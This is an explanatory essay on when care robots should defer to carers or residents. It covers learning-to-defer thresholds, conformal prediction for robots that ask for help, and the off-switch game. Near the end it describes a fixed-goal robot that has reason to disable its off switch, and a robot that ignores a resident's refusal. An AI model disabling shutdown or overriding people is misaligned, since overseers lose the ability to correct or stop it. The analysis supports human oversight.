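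That changes if each call carries a penalty *c*. The expected loss from deferring is then 1 − *a* + *c*, and the model should defer only when *a* − *q* ≥ *c*. If *c* is 0.1, a gain of two percentage points no longer justifies a call, but a robot that is right 75 percent of the time should still call a carer who is right 90 percent of the time. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for any kind of loss, which is to defer when the human's decision would reduce the expected loss by at least *c*. Robots in care need this general version because some mistakes do far more harm than others.

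### Learning the rule from examples

Nobody knows *a* and *q* exactly, so the model has to learn when to defer from examples that include the input, the right answer and the human's answer. The loss above is hard to use in training because it only counts errors, so a small improvement in the model's scores often leaves it unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag therefore replaced it with a smoother loss and gave the model an extra output, "defer", alongside the ordinary labels. Each training example raises the score of the right label. If the human got that example right, it also raises the score of "defer".

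They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the best rule. Each label's score approaches its probability divided by 1 + *a*, and the "defer" score approaches *a* divided by 1 + *a*. For the robot with a 75 percent chance and the carer with a 90 percent chance, the two scores would be about 0.39 and 0.47, so the robot would defer.

Deferral can fail if engineers train the model alone, estimate the human's accuracy separately and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag constructed an example with two groups of data, in which the human makes no mistakes on the larger group and the model can only draw a straight line between the classes. If engineers train the model alone, it does badly on both groups because the line is a compromise between them. Training it together with the deferral rule allows it to specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to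 the human.

Specialisation could be dangerous in care because a carer doesn't always come when called. A robot trained this way might be worst at reading the residents whom carers read most easily, since it would normally leave them to the carers. If nobody came, it would have to act on its own poor estimates. Engineers can avoid this by leaving a finished model unchanged and training only the deferral rule. Soen and colleagues do this, mainly because retraining large models is expensive.

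### A threshold for three in the morning

The resident with dementia who is walking towards the front door at 3 a.m. shows how much the losses matter. To keep the arithmetic simple, the robot has two options, which are to reassure her by itself or to call the carer. The losses are invented:

| | Serious distress | No serious distress |
|---|---|---|
| The robot acts alone | 100 | 1 |
| The robot calls the carer | 10 | 6 |

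If the resident is in severe pain and the robot only chats to her, the loss is 100. If it calls a carer, the loss is 10, since she still has to wait. If nothing serious is wrong, the loss is 6 if the robot calls a carer, mostly because the carer has to leave somebody else, and 1 if the robot reassures her itself.

Let *p* be the probability that the distress is serious. The expected losses are:

acting alone: 100*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 99*p*

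calling: 10*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 + 4*p*

The two expected losses are equal when 95*p* = 5, so the robot should call the carer once *p* exceeds about 5 percent. It should call even if it is 94 percent sure that nothing serious is wrong, because an unnecessary call adds only 5 to the loss, whereas failing to make a necessary one adds 90.

Now suppose the carer misses half the calls. When she misses a call about serious distress, the loss is 100, the same as if the robot had acted alone, so the average loss from calling in serious cases rises from 10 to 55. The loss from an unnecessary call is still 6, assuming the call disturbs the carer and interrupts the robot's conversation with the resident even if nobody comes. The expected loss from calling is now 6 + 49*p*, which equals the expected loss from acting alone, 1 + 99*p*, when *p* is 10 percent.

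The threshold has doubled, although the robot is no better at calming people or judging their distress. Calling has become less useful, so the robot needs a stronger reason to do it. The effect grows quickly as the carer misses more calls:

| Calls missed | The robot calls above |
|---|---|
| none | 5% |
| 25% | 7% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 75% | 18% |
| 90% | 36% |
| all | never |

A robot that followed this rule would call less often in an understaffed home. If the probability of serious distress were 8 percent, it would call a reliable carer, with an expected loss of 6.3. If the only carer available missed half the calls, it would act alone, with an expected loss of 8.9. A manager who saw only the number of calls might conclude that the robot was working well and that the home needed fewer night staff. Fewer staff would miss more calls, which would further raise the probability of distress at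 which the robot calls.

A home could avoid this by setting the threshold as if every call got an answer, and treating each missed call as a staffing failure. At 8 percent, calling the unreliable carer has an expected loss of 9.9, which is 1.0 more than letting the robot act alone. That extra loss seems acceptable in exchange for records that show the staffing shortage.

### When the human's skill changes

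A carer may also answer every call but judge less well as her shift goes on. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists cleared 82.74 percent of the cases without cancer early in the morning, but only 71.70 percent late in the morning.

Mou and colleagues therefore let the human's chance of being right vary over time. One version of their system learns a separate "defer" output for each point in a working session. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one case to the next, so it can take account of whether the human was right on earlier cases. They compared both with standard learning to defer, using simulated humans whose accuracy changed. These are some of the results for the recurrent version:

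| Task | Simulated human | Standard | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting photographs into 10 categories | Follows the accuracy of a real annotator who got worse | 90.38% | 93.70% |
| Finding 14 conditions in chest X-rays | Tires over each working day and partly recovers | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Detecting hate speech in tweets | Declines steadily | 90.70% | 92.05% |

For the X-ray scores, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With photographs, the gains for two other annotators were smaller, at 2.15 and 0.92 percentage points. When the researchers used 200 recorded answers from each real annotator instead of simulating the annotators, the gains were about the same, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

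A hospital would probably gain less than the X-ray result suggests, because Mou and colleagues exaggerated the radiologists' decline to make the differences between methods visible. They have not tested the system with working clinicians.

Most of the improvement came from learning how the human's accuracy usually changes over a session. In the photograph task, withholding all feedback about the human's recent answers reduced the improvement by at most 0.36 percentage points. A care robot might therefore benefit from information about how carers' judgement tends to change over a night shift, without continually tracking each carer's accuracy. Feedback matters more when someone departs from the usual pattern, but Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use records of this feedback to monitor workers.

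A robot that stops handing decisions to a carer also stops getting feedback on her, because it only learns how well she is doing from the cases it passes to her. If it decided at 4 a.m. that she was too tired, it might not notice that she had recovered after her break. It would also make more decisions itself in the hours when the fewest people are awake to notice its mistakes. Mou and colleagues recognise this loss of oversight and say that experts should still be able to override the system.

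### A limited number of calls

Even a well-rested carer can answer only a limited number of calls. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) look for the best use of a fixed amount of human review. Their system decides cases below a lower threshold or above an upper one by itself and sends those in between to a human.

If the scores are well calibrated and the reviewer never makes a mistake, the way to get the most answers right is for the human to review the cases with scores closest to 0.5, because the machine is most likely to get those wrong. In simulations with 10,000 cases at a time, extra review eventually brought little benefit.

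Copying this rule in a care home would be a serious mistake. A classifier that is 90 percent sure two records match can record the match itself, but a robot that is 90 percent sure a resident is in serious distress still can't treat her pain. With the losses from the 3 a.m. example and a carer who answers every call, the benefit of calling is 95*p* − 5, which is 42.5 at a probability of 50 percent and 80.5 at 90 percent. If calls are scarce, the robot should make them for the residents most likely to be in serious distress.

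A nightly limit on calls creates another problem because a robot doesn't know at 1 a.m. who will need help at 5 a.m., whereas Muric and Minton choose their thresholds for a known distribution of scores. If the robot were allowed ten calls and had used them all by 5 a.m., it couldn't call a carer for an eleventh resident. A limit makes sense for minor matters, but it shouldn't apply to signs of an emergency.

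The budget in *budgeted deferral* can also apply to training. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) limits how often engineers consult experts, who may be people or other models, while training a system. Standard methods ask every expert about every example. The paper's method chooses one expert at random for each example, and is more likely to consult that expert if the deferral rules still under consideration disagree about the example. In experiments, it matched the accuracy of the standard approach with less than 40 percent of the queries. It could save carers many hours of judging videos for a developer, but it wouldn't reduce the calls they get at night.

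### Learned rules on unfamiliar images

A robot in a new home encounters new faces, different lighting and perhaps a different camera angle. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested how seven methods for deciding when a model should defer to a person cope with unfamiliar inputs. They used 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3 percent of which showed glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Two methods learned during training when to defer. The other five estimated the model's uncertainty and deferred when it exceeded a threshold.

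If a model defers the right images, its accuracy on the remaining ones should rise. On familiar images, both learned methods did well at first but got worse as they deferred more, one after deferring about 15 percent of images and the other after about 40 percent. Small changes in the penalty for deferring also caused large changes in how many images they deferred. One method had learned to defer mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly.

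Three of the uncertainty methods behaved as they should. The best was SWAG, which creates several slightly different versions of one trained network and measures how much their answers vary. Monte Carlo dropout got steadily worse as it deferred more, so estimating uncertainty does not guarantee success. The uncertainty methods were also often overconfident, and a small change in the threshold sometimes made them defer everything.

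Wundram and Baumgartner then made the images less familiar. Blurring them had little effect, but when they added random noise, only SWAG and one other uncertainty method still worked properly. None of the models classified glaucoma acceptably on photographs from a camera absent from the training data, so the researchers didn't analyse deferral any further.

The comparison favours uncertainty estimates, but it doesn't test the main advantage of learning to defer, which is choosing cases to suit a particular doctor's strengths and weaknesses. The learned methods had a fixed penalty for deferring and no information about any human's answers, and the researchers measured accuracy only on the images the models kept. The experiment therefore tested how well each method detects its own errors. It also covers only one dataset and two learned methods.

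A developer who installs a robot in a new home has no records of how the carers there judge the residents, so a learned rule would have little data to learn from. Starting with an uncertainty threshold and a check for novel inputs is probably safer. Even then, the result with the new camera is a reason to test the model in the home first, because no deferral rule can make up for a model that no longer works.

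### What the calculation leaves out

All the learned methods need a right answer for every training example, and one isn't always available, even in medicine. Manzo and Ive (2025), in *Hesitation is defeat?*, used radiology reports that software had labelled for fluid in the lungs. About 20 percent of the 64,003 training reports were labelled "uncertain", and their model's uncertainty correlated only modestly with the uncertainty in the reports. Mou and colleagues excluded uncertain labels from their X-ray experiment, but a robot can't exclude residents whose condition is unclear.

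The choice of label can even determine whether the robot hands over a decision. If developers treat the carer's judgement as the right answer, she is right by definition, and the robot should always defer to her if calling her has no drawbacks. If they use labels from strangers who watched a video, a carer who knows that a resident smiles when in pain will count as wrong. The robot may then appear more accurate than the carer and make the decision itself. Some questions, such as whether the resident should go back to bed or sit up for a while, have no right answer that a label could record.

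The human's accuracy is also hard to measure, because serious distress is rare and carers differ. If a carer has judged ten such cases and was right in nine, her true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 percent to nearly 100 percent. Her accuracy when labelling videos on a quiet afternoon may also be a poor guide to her accuracy at 3 a.m. with one line of text on her phone. The robot's *p* is no more certain, because it depends on an affect estimate that can be badly wrong for someone with a masked face.

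Treating each case separately also causes problems. In the earlier example of 800 readings a night, the system raised about 78 alarms, and the distress was serious in 19 percent of them. That is well above the 5 percent threshold, so the robot should call every time. By the formula, the benefit far outweighs the harm, since the 15 or so correct calls save 90 each, about 1,350 in total, while the 63 unnecessary ones add 5 each, about 315. But this assumes that the sixty-third unnecessary call does no more harm than the first, and that the carer still responds as quickly after it. If false alarms lead her to miss more than about three-quarters of the calls, the threshold rises above 19 percent, and the robot, following the same rule, would stop calling altogether.

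The figure of 6 for an unnecessary call mainly reflects the carer's time. The call may also harm the resident, if the robot sends video of her in her nightdress to a stranger or if its ringing frightens her. Doubling the figure to 12 to account for this harm would raise the threshold from about 5 to 11 percent. Making the call less harmful, for instance by sending a short text without pictures, would often be better than calling less often.

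Delay is harder to include in the calculation. A long wait for help is often a reason to call sooner, but the calculation gives the opposite result. If a slow response raised the loss in serious cases from 10 to 40, the threshold would rise to almost 8 percent, so the robot would call less readily when help was further away. The calculation can't account for the value of calling early because it assumes the robot decides only once. A real robot could talk to the resident for a minute, check whether she was calmer and call if she wasn't, or warn a distant carer early and cancel the request later.

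The robot could also keep talking to the resident after it calls. Suppose an unanswered call then leaves everyone exactly as well off as if the robot had acted alone, with a loss of 100 if the distress is serious and 1 if it isn't. Calling adds a chance that a carer will come and changes nothing else. If an answered call is better than acting alone, so is any chance of one, and the threshold stays at about 5 percent however many calls the carer misses. The earlier rise to 10 percent came entirely from assuming a loss of 6 for an unnecessary call even when nobody responds.

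Even a missed call usually causes some loss, because the phone still buzzes while the carer is lifting someone. If that loss is 3 when nothing serious is wrong, and the carer misses half the calls, the threshold for calling is about 7 percent. Good waiting behaviour can therefore remove much of the reason for calling less in an understaffed home, but it can't replace the missing staff. When the probability of serious distress is 20 percent, the expected loss is 6.8 if the carer answers every call, but about 14 if she misses half of them, even with the robot at the resident's side.

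## Robots that ask for help

The 3 a.m. threshold depends on figures that no care home has, such as the loss from an unanswered call. Robotics researchers often start from an acceptable error rate instead, and use labelled examples to work out how unsure a robot can be before it must ask for help. Their robots have mostly sorted toy food, moved cups and explored rough ground, so the evidence is more about objects and instructions than feelings.

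### From scores to a question

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) developed this approach in *Robots That Ask For Help* for robots that plan with a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Someone might tell such a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The robot should ask which one, because the metal bowl could start a fire. The model's own probabilities are a poor guide to when the robot should ask, since the model can be confident about a wrong plan.

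Ren and colleagues corrected for this with *conformal prediction*, a method that turns a model's scores into sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. It works as follows:

1. Collect cases like those the robot will meet. For each one, the language model proposes four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and a person marks the right option.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. A high score means that the model did badly.
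3. Sort the scores and pick a cutoff. With *n* cases and an error rate of ε, the cutoff is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
4. In a new case, keep every option for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the cutoff.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

With 99 cases and an error rate of 10 percent, the position is 100 × 0.9, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.82. The robot then keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.18. A resident who feels cold asks it to bring "the blue one":

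| Option | Probability | 1 − probability | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cardigan | 0.52 | 0.48 | yes |
| Blue blanket | 0.31 | 0.69 | yes |
| Blue scarf | 0.09 | 0.91 | no |
| Blue cup | 0.02 | 0.98 | no |
| Something not listed | 0.06 | 0.94 | no |

Two options remain, so the robot asks whether she means the cardigan or the blanket. If the cardigan had a probability of 0.85, no other option could reach 0.18, so the robot would fetch the cardigan without asking.

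The cutoff is the 90th score because of where a new case's score is likely to rank. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked together. It therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being no higher than the cutoff, in which case the right option is in the set.

This argument holds even if the model is poor. A poor model gets high scores, which raise the cutoff, lengthen the sets and lead to more questions. In one of Ren and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 tended to favour the last options on the list. It still met the target, but it needed help in 86 percent of cases, compared with 67 percent for a better model.

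The method needs enough cases. With eight cases and a 10 percent error rate, the formula calls for the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the robot would have to keep every option. An error rate of 1 percent requires at least 99 cases.

### How often the robots asked

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, but its language model had information about only some of them. Ren and colleagues set a target success rate of 75 percent. Over 50 trials, the robot planned correctly in 76 percent and completed the task in 74 percent, compared with 38 percent without help. It asked for help at 58 percent of steps and at least once in 92 percent of trials. A simpler method, which adds up the model's probabilities until they reach a set total, had to ask in every trial to plan equally well.

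In an office kitchen, a mobile robot with a target of 85 percent chose the right plan 87 percent of the time but completed only 76 percent of the tasks. The guarantee applies only to the choice of plan, and a robot can choose the right bowl but still drop it. Ren and colleagues say they also assume that the text given to the model describes everything relevant in the room and that the person who helps always answers correctly.

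### An average, and whose average it is

The 90 percent in the example is an average over every batch of calibration cases the developer might have collected, and over new cases. With a single batch of 99, the true rate is usually between 83 and 95 percent. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and a stricter cutoff, to be 99 percent sure of meeting the target with the batch they had. Labelling took them about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

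The guarantee is also an average over people. Suppose nine in ten readings in a care home come from residents with expressive faces, and the robot's sets contain the right label for 95 percent of those readings but only 45 percent of readings from residents with masked faces. The rate for the whole home is still 90 percent. *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that no method can guarantee an exact rate for every individual input without strong assumptions. A carer therefore can't use the guarantee to judge how likely the robot is to be right about a particular resident on a given night.

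A developer can calibrate separately for each group, but each group then has fewer cases. Equal rates can also hide unequal service, because one group may get short, useful sets and another long ones. When Liu and colleagues used language models as stand-ins for human decision-makers, equalising the rates often made the benefits less equal, while results tended to be fairer when sets were similar in length. With a care robot, long sets would mean more questions for residents with masked faces. The extra questions may be justified, since the robot can tell less about these residents, but the residents would have to put up with the interruptions.

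Rare conditions cause a worse problem. In the earlier example of 800 readings a night, a program that never raised an alarm was 98 percent accurate. It would meet a 90 percent target even though the robot would never call anyone. To prevent this, the developer has to calibrate only on cases of serious distress. The developer could then promise that the robot keeps serious distress on its list in at least 90 percent of such cases.

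The error rate includes cases in which the robot asks for help, so it may be higher when the robot acts alone. If the robot asks for help in half of all cases and all the errors occur in the other half, an overall error rate of 10 percent means that it gets 20 percent of its own decisions wrong.

### Asking a question or asking for hands

Sometimes a robot understands an instruction but can't carry it out, and asking a question won't help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents a system that distinguishes this problem from an ambiguous instruction. A robot arm generates ten possible movements, and a learned simulator predicts the result of each. A vision-language model then describes the results in words and judges which of them fit the instruction, always with "none of the above" as an option.

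Conformal prediction then produces the set. If it contains one outcome, the arm goes ahead. If it contains several, the robot asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks for a physical correction, and a person steers the arm with a hand controller. The system learns from these corrections.

Yuan and colleagues calibrated the system on 80 cases, half of them with ambiguous instructions such as "move the cup to a bin", and aimed for 85 percent. In 20 trials with ambiguous instructions, an earlier version without calibration put the cup in the right place 10 times. Asking questions raised this to 13, and learning from corrections to 16. On average, people had to step in for 6 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent when a person watched and decided when to intervene, and 16 percent when the robot called for help whenever several copies of its control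 program disagreed.

In care, wrong actions matter more than successes. The arm did the wrong thing in 8 of the 20 trials without calibration, and in 2 when it could ask questions. After learning from corrections, it did so in 4, because it acted in cases where it had asked for help before. These numbers are too small to show a trend, but a care home would want to know about such a change even if the success rate had risen. The test instructions came from the same list as the calibration instructions, so the experiment didn't show how the system handles unfamiliar requests.

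In care, it is useful to distinguish between a robot that is unsure what someone wants and one that cannot help. If a resident at the door might want either the toilet or a walk, the robot can ask her. If she is in pain and nothing the robot can do would help, it should call a carer. Many emotion classifiers have to choose from a fixed list of labels that has no equivalent of "none of the above".

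### Predicting the need for help

Robots increasingly run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. They produce a movement as a string of tokens, small units like the word fragments in a chatbot's text, so there is no short list of plans to choose from. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) tested whether a model's uncertainty about its tokens could predict when it needed help.

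For each token, their system records how widely the model spread its probabilities, how improbable the chosen token was, and two estimates that separate ambiguity in the situation from gaps in the model's knowledge. A small neural network reads these four numbers for all the tokens in a step and decides whether to request help. Karli and colleagues trained one version on labels for every step and another only on whether each attempt succeeded. They compared both with conformal prediction based on one uncertainty number per step. The tests used 160 attempts at four tasks in a toy kitchen, such as lifting a carrot:

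| Method | Steps needing help that it caught | Requests that were needed |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on every step | 78% | 80% |
| Network trained on outcomes only | 19% | 85% |
| Conformal prediction | 82% | 32% |

Conformal prediction caught slightly more of the steps that needed help and met the researchers' target of missing no more than 20 percent of them, but two-thirds of its requests were unnecessary. This is probably because the single uncertainty number separates good steps from bad ones poorly. Applying conformal calibration to the network's output instead might give fewer false alarms and a stated limit on missed steps, though Karli and colleagues did not try this.

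Karli and colleagues found that the network trained on outcomes gave no signal until a problem was well advanced. This is a concern for care, where outcomes are often all that anyone records. Care home staff know whether a resident fell, but seldom when somebody should have gone to her. Labelling every step works better, but it takes an expert's time, and the researchers call such labels subjective even for a task as simple as lifting a carrot.

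### Learning when help will pay off

A robot may need help that the available person can't give. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot trained to request help when it was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to improve matters. This resembles the comparison in learning to defer, but the system learns from the outcomes of earlier interventions and doesn't need a right answer for each case.

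They trained it on 134 simulated exploration runs, using *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. An alert earned a reward if a person responded and the robot then explored new ground. An unanswered alert earned a reward if the robot stayed stuck and a penalty if it freed itself. So the robot did not learn to stop calling just because a busy operator ignored a justified alert. The 3 a.m. rule lacked this protection, because missed calls raised its threshold.

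Twenty participants then supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors in three ten-minute sessions while checking objects it had detected. In one session the robot sent no alerts. In another it followed fixed rules, such as sending an alert after moving less than four centimetres in 12 seconds. In the third it used the learned policy.

| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
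| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy led to more exploration with fewer interruptions, and participants found the work less demanding. Their trust in the robot and their ratings of how useful the alerts were did not differ significantly between sessions. Most participants were novices at supervising robots.

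Explored area is easy to measure within seconds, but care has no such measure, and an obvious substitute could do harm. If the robot were rewarded for how much calmer a resident looked once a carer came, it would learn to call about people who are easily soothed and to stop calling about a resident whose pain no visit relieves. Jiang and colleagues could also check that people helped by replaying 40 simulated situations with and without an intervention, whereas nobody can replay a resident's night without the carer's visit.

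### What changes when the uncertainty is about a person

Few researchers have studied robots that account for uncertainty about the person in front of them. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works on systems that adapt to people, and only 10 modelled any uncertainty about the human.

Yu, Long and Tang (2025), in *Coverage-Guaranteed Speech Emotion Recognition via Calibrated Uncertainty-Adaptive Prediction Sets*, came closer by applying conformal prediction to emotion in voices, aiming to detect angry drivers. They report that their prediction sets contained the right label at the guaranteed rate for six models and two datasets. But the speakers in both datasets were actors. The right label was the emotion the actor was supposed to convey in one dataset and the emotion most human judges perceived in the other.

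In care, people may disagree about the right label. Suppose five carers watch a clip of a resident, and three label it "calm" and two "in pain". The majority label is "calm", so a robot whose prediction set contains only "calm" counts as correct, even though two carers would object. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) reports a simulation with known true labels, in which sets calibrated on voted labels missed the true label far too often.

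The developer could keep all five labels instead. But five opinions about one clip are not five independent cases, which undermines the argument about 100 equally likely positions. According to *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025), the existing correction for this guarantees only 1 − 2ε, so a developer who aims for 90 percent can promise only 80 percent. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) reports that models trained on majority labels are biased against annotators who disagree with the majority. In a care home, the annotator who disagrees might be the only carer who knows how a resident behaves in pain.

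Carers may find it easier to agree on what to do than on what a resident feels. If they can't decide whether she is frightened or in pain, they may still all say that somebody should go to her. The developer could therefore label each case with acceptable actions instead of emotions. Ren and colleagues extend their method to cases with several acceptable actions, and this version guarantees that the set contains at least one of them.

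### A resident unlike the others

The guarantee no longer holds when new cases differ systematically from the calibration cases. Yu and colleagues note that this often happens with speech, because speakers, sessions and background noise vary. Their remedy adjusts the sets as new cases arrive, but it uses the true label of each case after making a prediction. A care robot could use this method only if someone kept telling it how the resident had really felt.

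*SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) is more cautious, claiming a guarantee only for conditions like those in calibration and treating everything else as an ordinary experiment. A separate monitor measures how far the robot control model's internal state is from its states during normal operation, and the robot can pause if the distance is too great. A similar monitor could flag a resident whose face or voice is unlike any in the calibration data. But while pausing is safe for an arm above a table, it is much less safe for a humanoid supporting someone who is walking.

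### While the robot waits

Unlike the bowls on the counter, a resident can change while the robot waits for an answer. She may be calm when the robot sends its question and at the front door by the time someone replies. The robot's set of possible labels describes her only at the moment of the reading, so the robot has to keep taking readings, and each one could be wrong. If each set had a 90 percent chance of containing the right label and the errors were independent, there would be only a 35 percent chance that ten sets in a row all contained it.

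The robot's own behaviour also changes later readings. Ren and colleagues handled this in multi-step tasks by treating each sequence as one case and scoring it by its worst step. The guarantee then covers the whole task, but the prediction sets get larger and the robot asks for help more often. In care, a sequence would have to run from the first sign of distress until someone had resolved it, including everything the robot said and did in between. If the developer changed how the robot behaves while waiting, the old sequences would no longer represent the new ones. Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after each round of learning for a similar reason.

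### When the question is part of the problem

The methods above assume that people answer the robot's questions reliably. A resident with dementia may say that she is fine when she isn't, or agree to whatever the robot mentions first. Suppose the robot's sets contain the right option in 90 of 100 cases, and it asks her to choose in 60 of those 90 and acts without asking in the other 30. If she picks the right option three times out of four, the robot ends up with the right one in only 75 cases, even though its sets contain it as often as promised.

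A question can also upset her. If a robot in a dark hallway asks "Are you in pain?", it could frighten a woman who had only been restless, and the question would then have changed the state it was meant to assess. None of the robot experiments above tested this. Jiang and colleagues measured how requests affected the people who received them, but those people were operators at a screen.

*PACT* (2026) penalises a robot for asking questions by dividing its share of correct actions by 1 plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is right 90 percent of the time and asks a question at every second step scores 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6, the same as one that never asks and is right 60 percent of the time. That is a heavy penalty if the mistakes are serious, and it is the same whether the robot asks an engineer or a frightened resident. A care robot would need a heavier penalty for questions that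 have upset a particular person before. It could also ask a carer, which spares the resident but takes up the carer's time.

### The data a guarantee would need

To make a defensible promise about serious distress, a developer would need recordings of complete episodes in care homes, by day and night, with the robot behaving as it will in use. If a home has two such episodes a week, collecting 99 takes about a year.

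Even then, 99 episodes from five residents would be a poor basis for a guarantee about a sixth, because one person's episodes resemble each other. To cover the next resident, the developer should draw about one episode from each of 99 people, which means recruiting several homes. A separate guarantee for residents with Parkinson's disease would need its own sample. At a 10 percent error rate, a guarantee for a single resident would need at least nine labelled episodes from that resident, and would hold only if new episodes were like the labelled ones.

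The labels should come from the residents where possible, perhaps once they are calm again. Otherwise, several carers who know the resident could record their judgements separately, and the developer should keep their disagreements on record. Later findings, such as a fracture or infection, could correct labels that everyone got wrong at the time. To learn whether the robot's questions do harm, researchers could have it ask in a random half of minor cases, where either choice is acceptable, and compare how the residents fare.

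Checks would have to continue after installation, because a robot that wrongly decides a resident is fine doesn't call for help and leaves no record of the mistake. A carer could visit a random sample of residents the robot had handled alone. If 60 such visits found no missed distress, the robot could still plausibly be missing it in as many as 5 percent of the cases it handles alone.

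## Why a machine should give way to a person, and when it should not

Learning to defer and conformal prediction can determine when a robot should ask for help, but they assume that it will accept the answer. A robot could ask a resident, hear "no" and carry on because it still estimates that the action is good for her. A short mathematical argument shows why it should usually give way, but the argument depends on conditions that often do not hold in care and are even harder to meet when the robot reads emotions.

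### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot with an off switch that a human can press but the robot can disable. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable the switch, since it can't achieve the goal once switched off. The researchers asked when leaving the switch alone would serve the robot's own goal better.

Suppose a robot could take a resident's arm and lead her back to bed. It can do so at once, giving her no chance to stop it. It can announce the action and wait for her to allow or forbid it. Or it can do nothing. Let *U* be the value of the action to her, where doing nothing has a value of 0. The argument has three premises:

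1. The robot's goal is to do what is good for her, but it is unsure whether *U* is positive or negative.
2. Her choice depends on *U*. She allows the action if it is good for her and forbids it if it is bad.
3. Asking her has no drawbacks, and the robot has no other way to learn about *U*.

If the robot acts at once, the expected value is E[*U*], the average of *U* over everything the robot considers possible. If it waits, she lets good actions through and blocks bad ones, so the result is *U* when *U* is positive and 0 otherwise, or max(*U*, 0) for short. That is never less than *U* and never less than 0, so the same holds for the averages:

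E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Waiting is therefore at least as good as acting or doing nothing, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This holds even if the robot is 99 percent sure the action is good, because she would stop it only in the other 1 percent of cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information can't make a decision worse on average.

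The argument rests mainly on the premise that her choice depends on *U*. If lightning cuts the robot's power, the interruption has nothing to do with whether the action was good, so the robot gains nothing by exposing itself to lightning. The robot gains from letting her say "no" only to the extent that her answer reflects what is good for her.

### How often the person can be wrong

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

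acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

deferring to someone who never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The difference of 4 is the harm she prevents. If she chooses wrongly at a rate *e*, she allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*:

deferring to someone who errs: 0.6 × 10(1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10*e* = 6 − 10*e*

This is more than 2 as long as *e* is below 0.4. A resident who is wrong about her own interests three times in ten should still have the last word here, because the robot would be wrong four times in ten. The limit changes with the robot's confidence and with the harm a bad action does:

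| Chance that the action is good | Value if good / bad | Acting | Deferring | Deferring is best while *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +10 / −10 | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 40% |
| 95% | +10 / −10 | 9 | 9.5 − 10*e* | 5% |
| 60% | +10 / −50 | −14 | 6 − 26*e* | 23% |

The robot should never act alone when a bad action would do great harm. If the person it would ask is wrong a quarter of the time, leaving the action out is better than asking.

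A robot that assigns high confidence to its own judgment will rarely defer to a person, which is dangerous if that confidence is misplaced. In the earlier example of a man with a masked face, the model gave a 95 percent probability that he was calm when there was a one in three chance that he was in distress. If a robot were equally overconfident that an action suited him, it would ignore anyone who erred more than 5 percent of the time, when it should ignore only those who erred more than 33 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise caution designers that overconfidence makes a robot hard to correct, though they add that a robot with too little confidence is of little use.

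They also modelled people who make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The left term is the value of the information in her choice, which grows with the robot's uncertainty and is zero if her choice does not depend on *U*. The right term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

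Their example of a person who shouldn't have the switch is a toddler alone in a self-driving car on the way to preschool. The car's task is clear, and the toddler can't judge how well it is driving. They add that the same argument would clearly not apply to an adult with a physical disability. That distinction matters in care, where staff and machines can easily mistake frailty for poor judgement. But residents' mistakes can also be serious. A woman with dementia may choose her cardigan sensibly and then walk out into the snow in her nightdress.

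### The case against plain obedience

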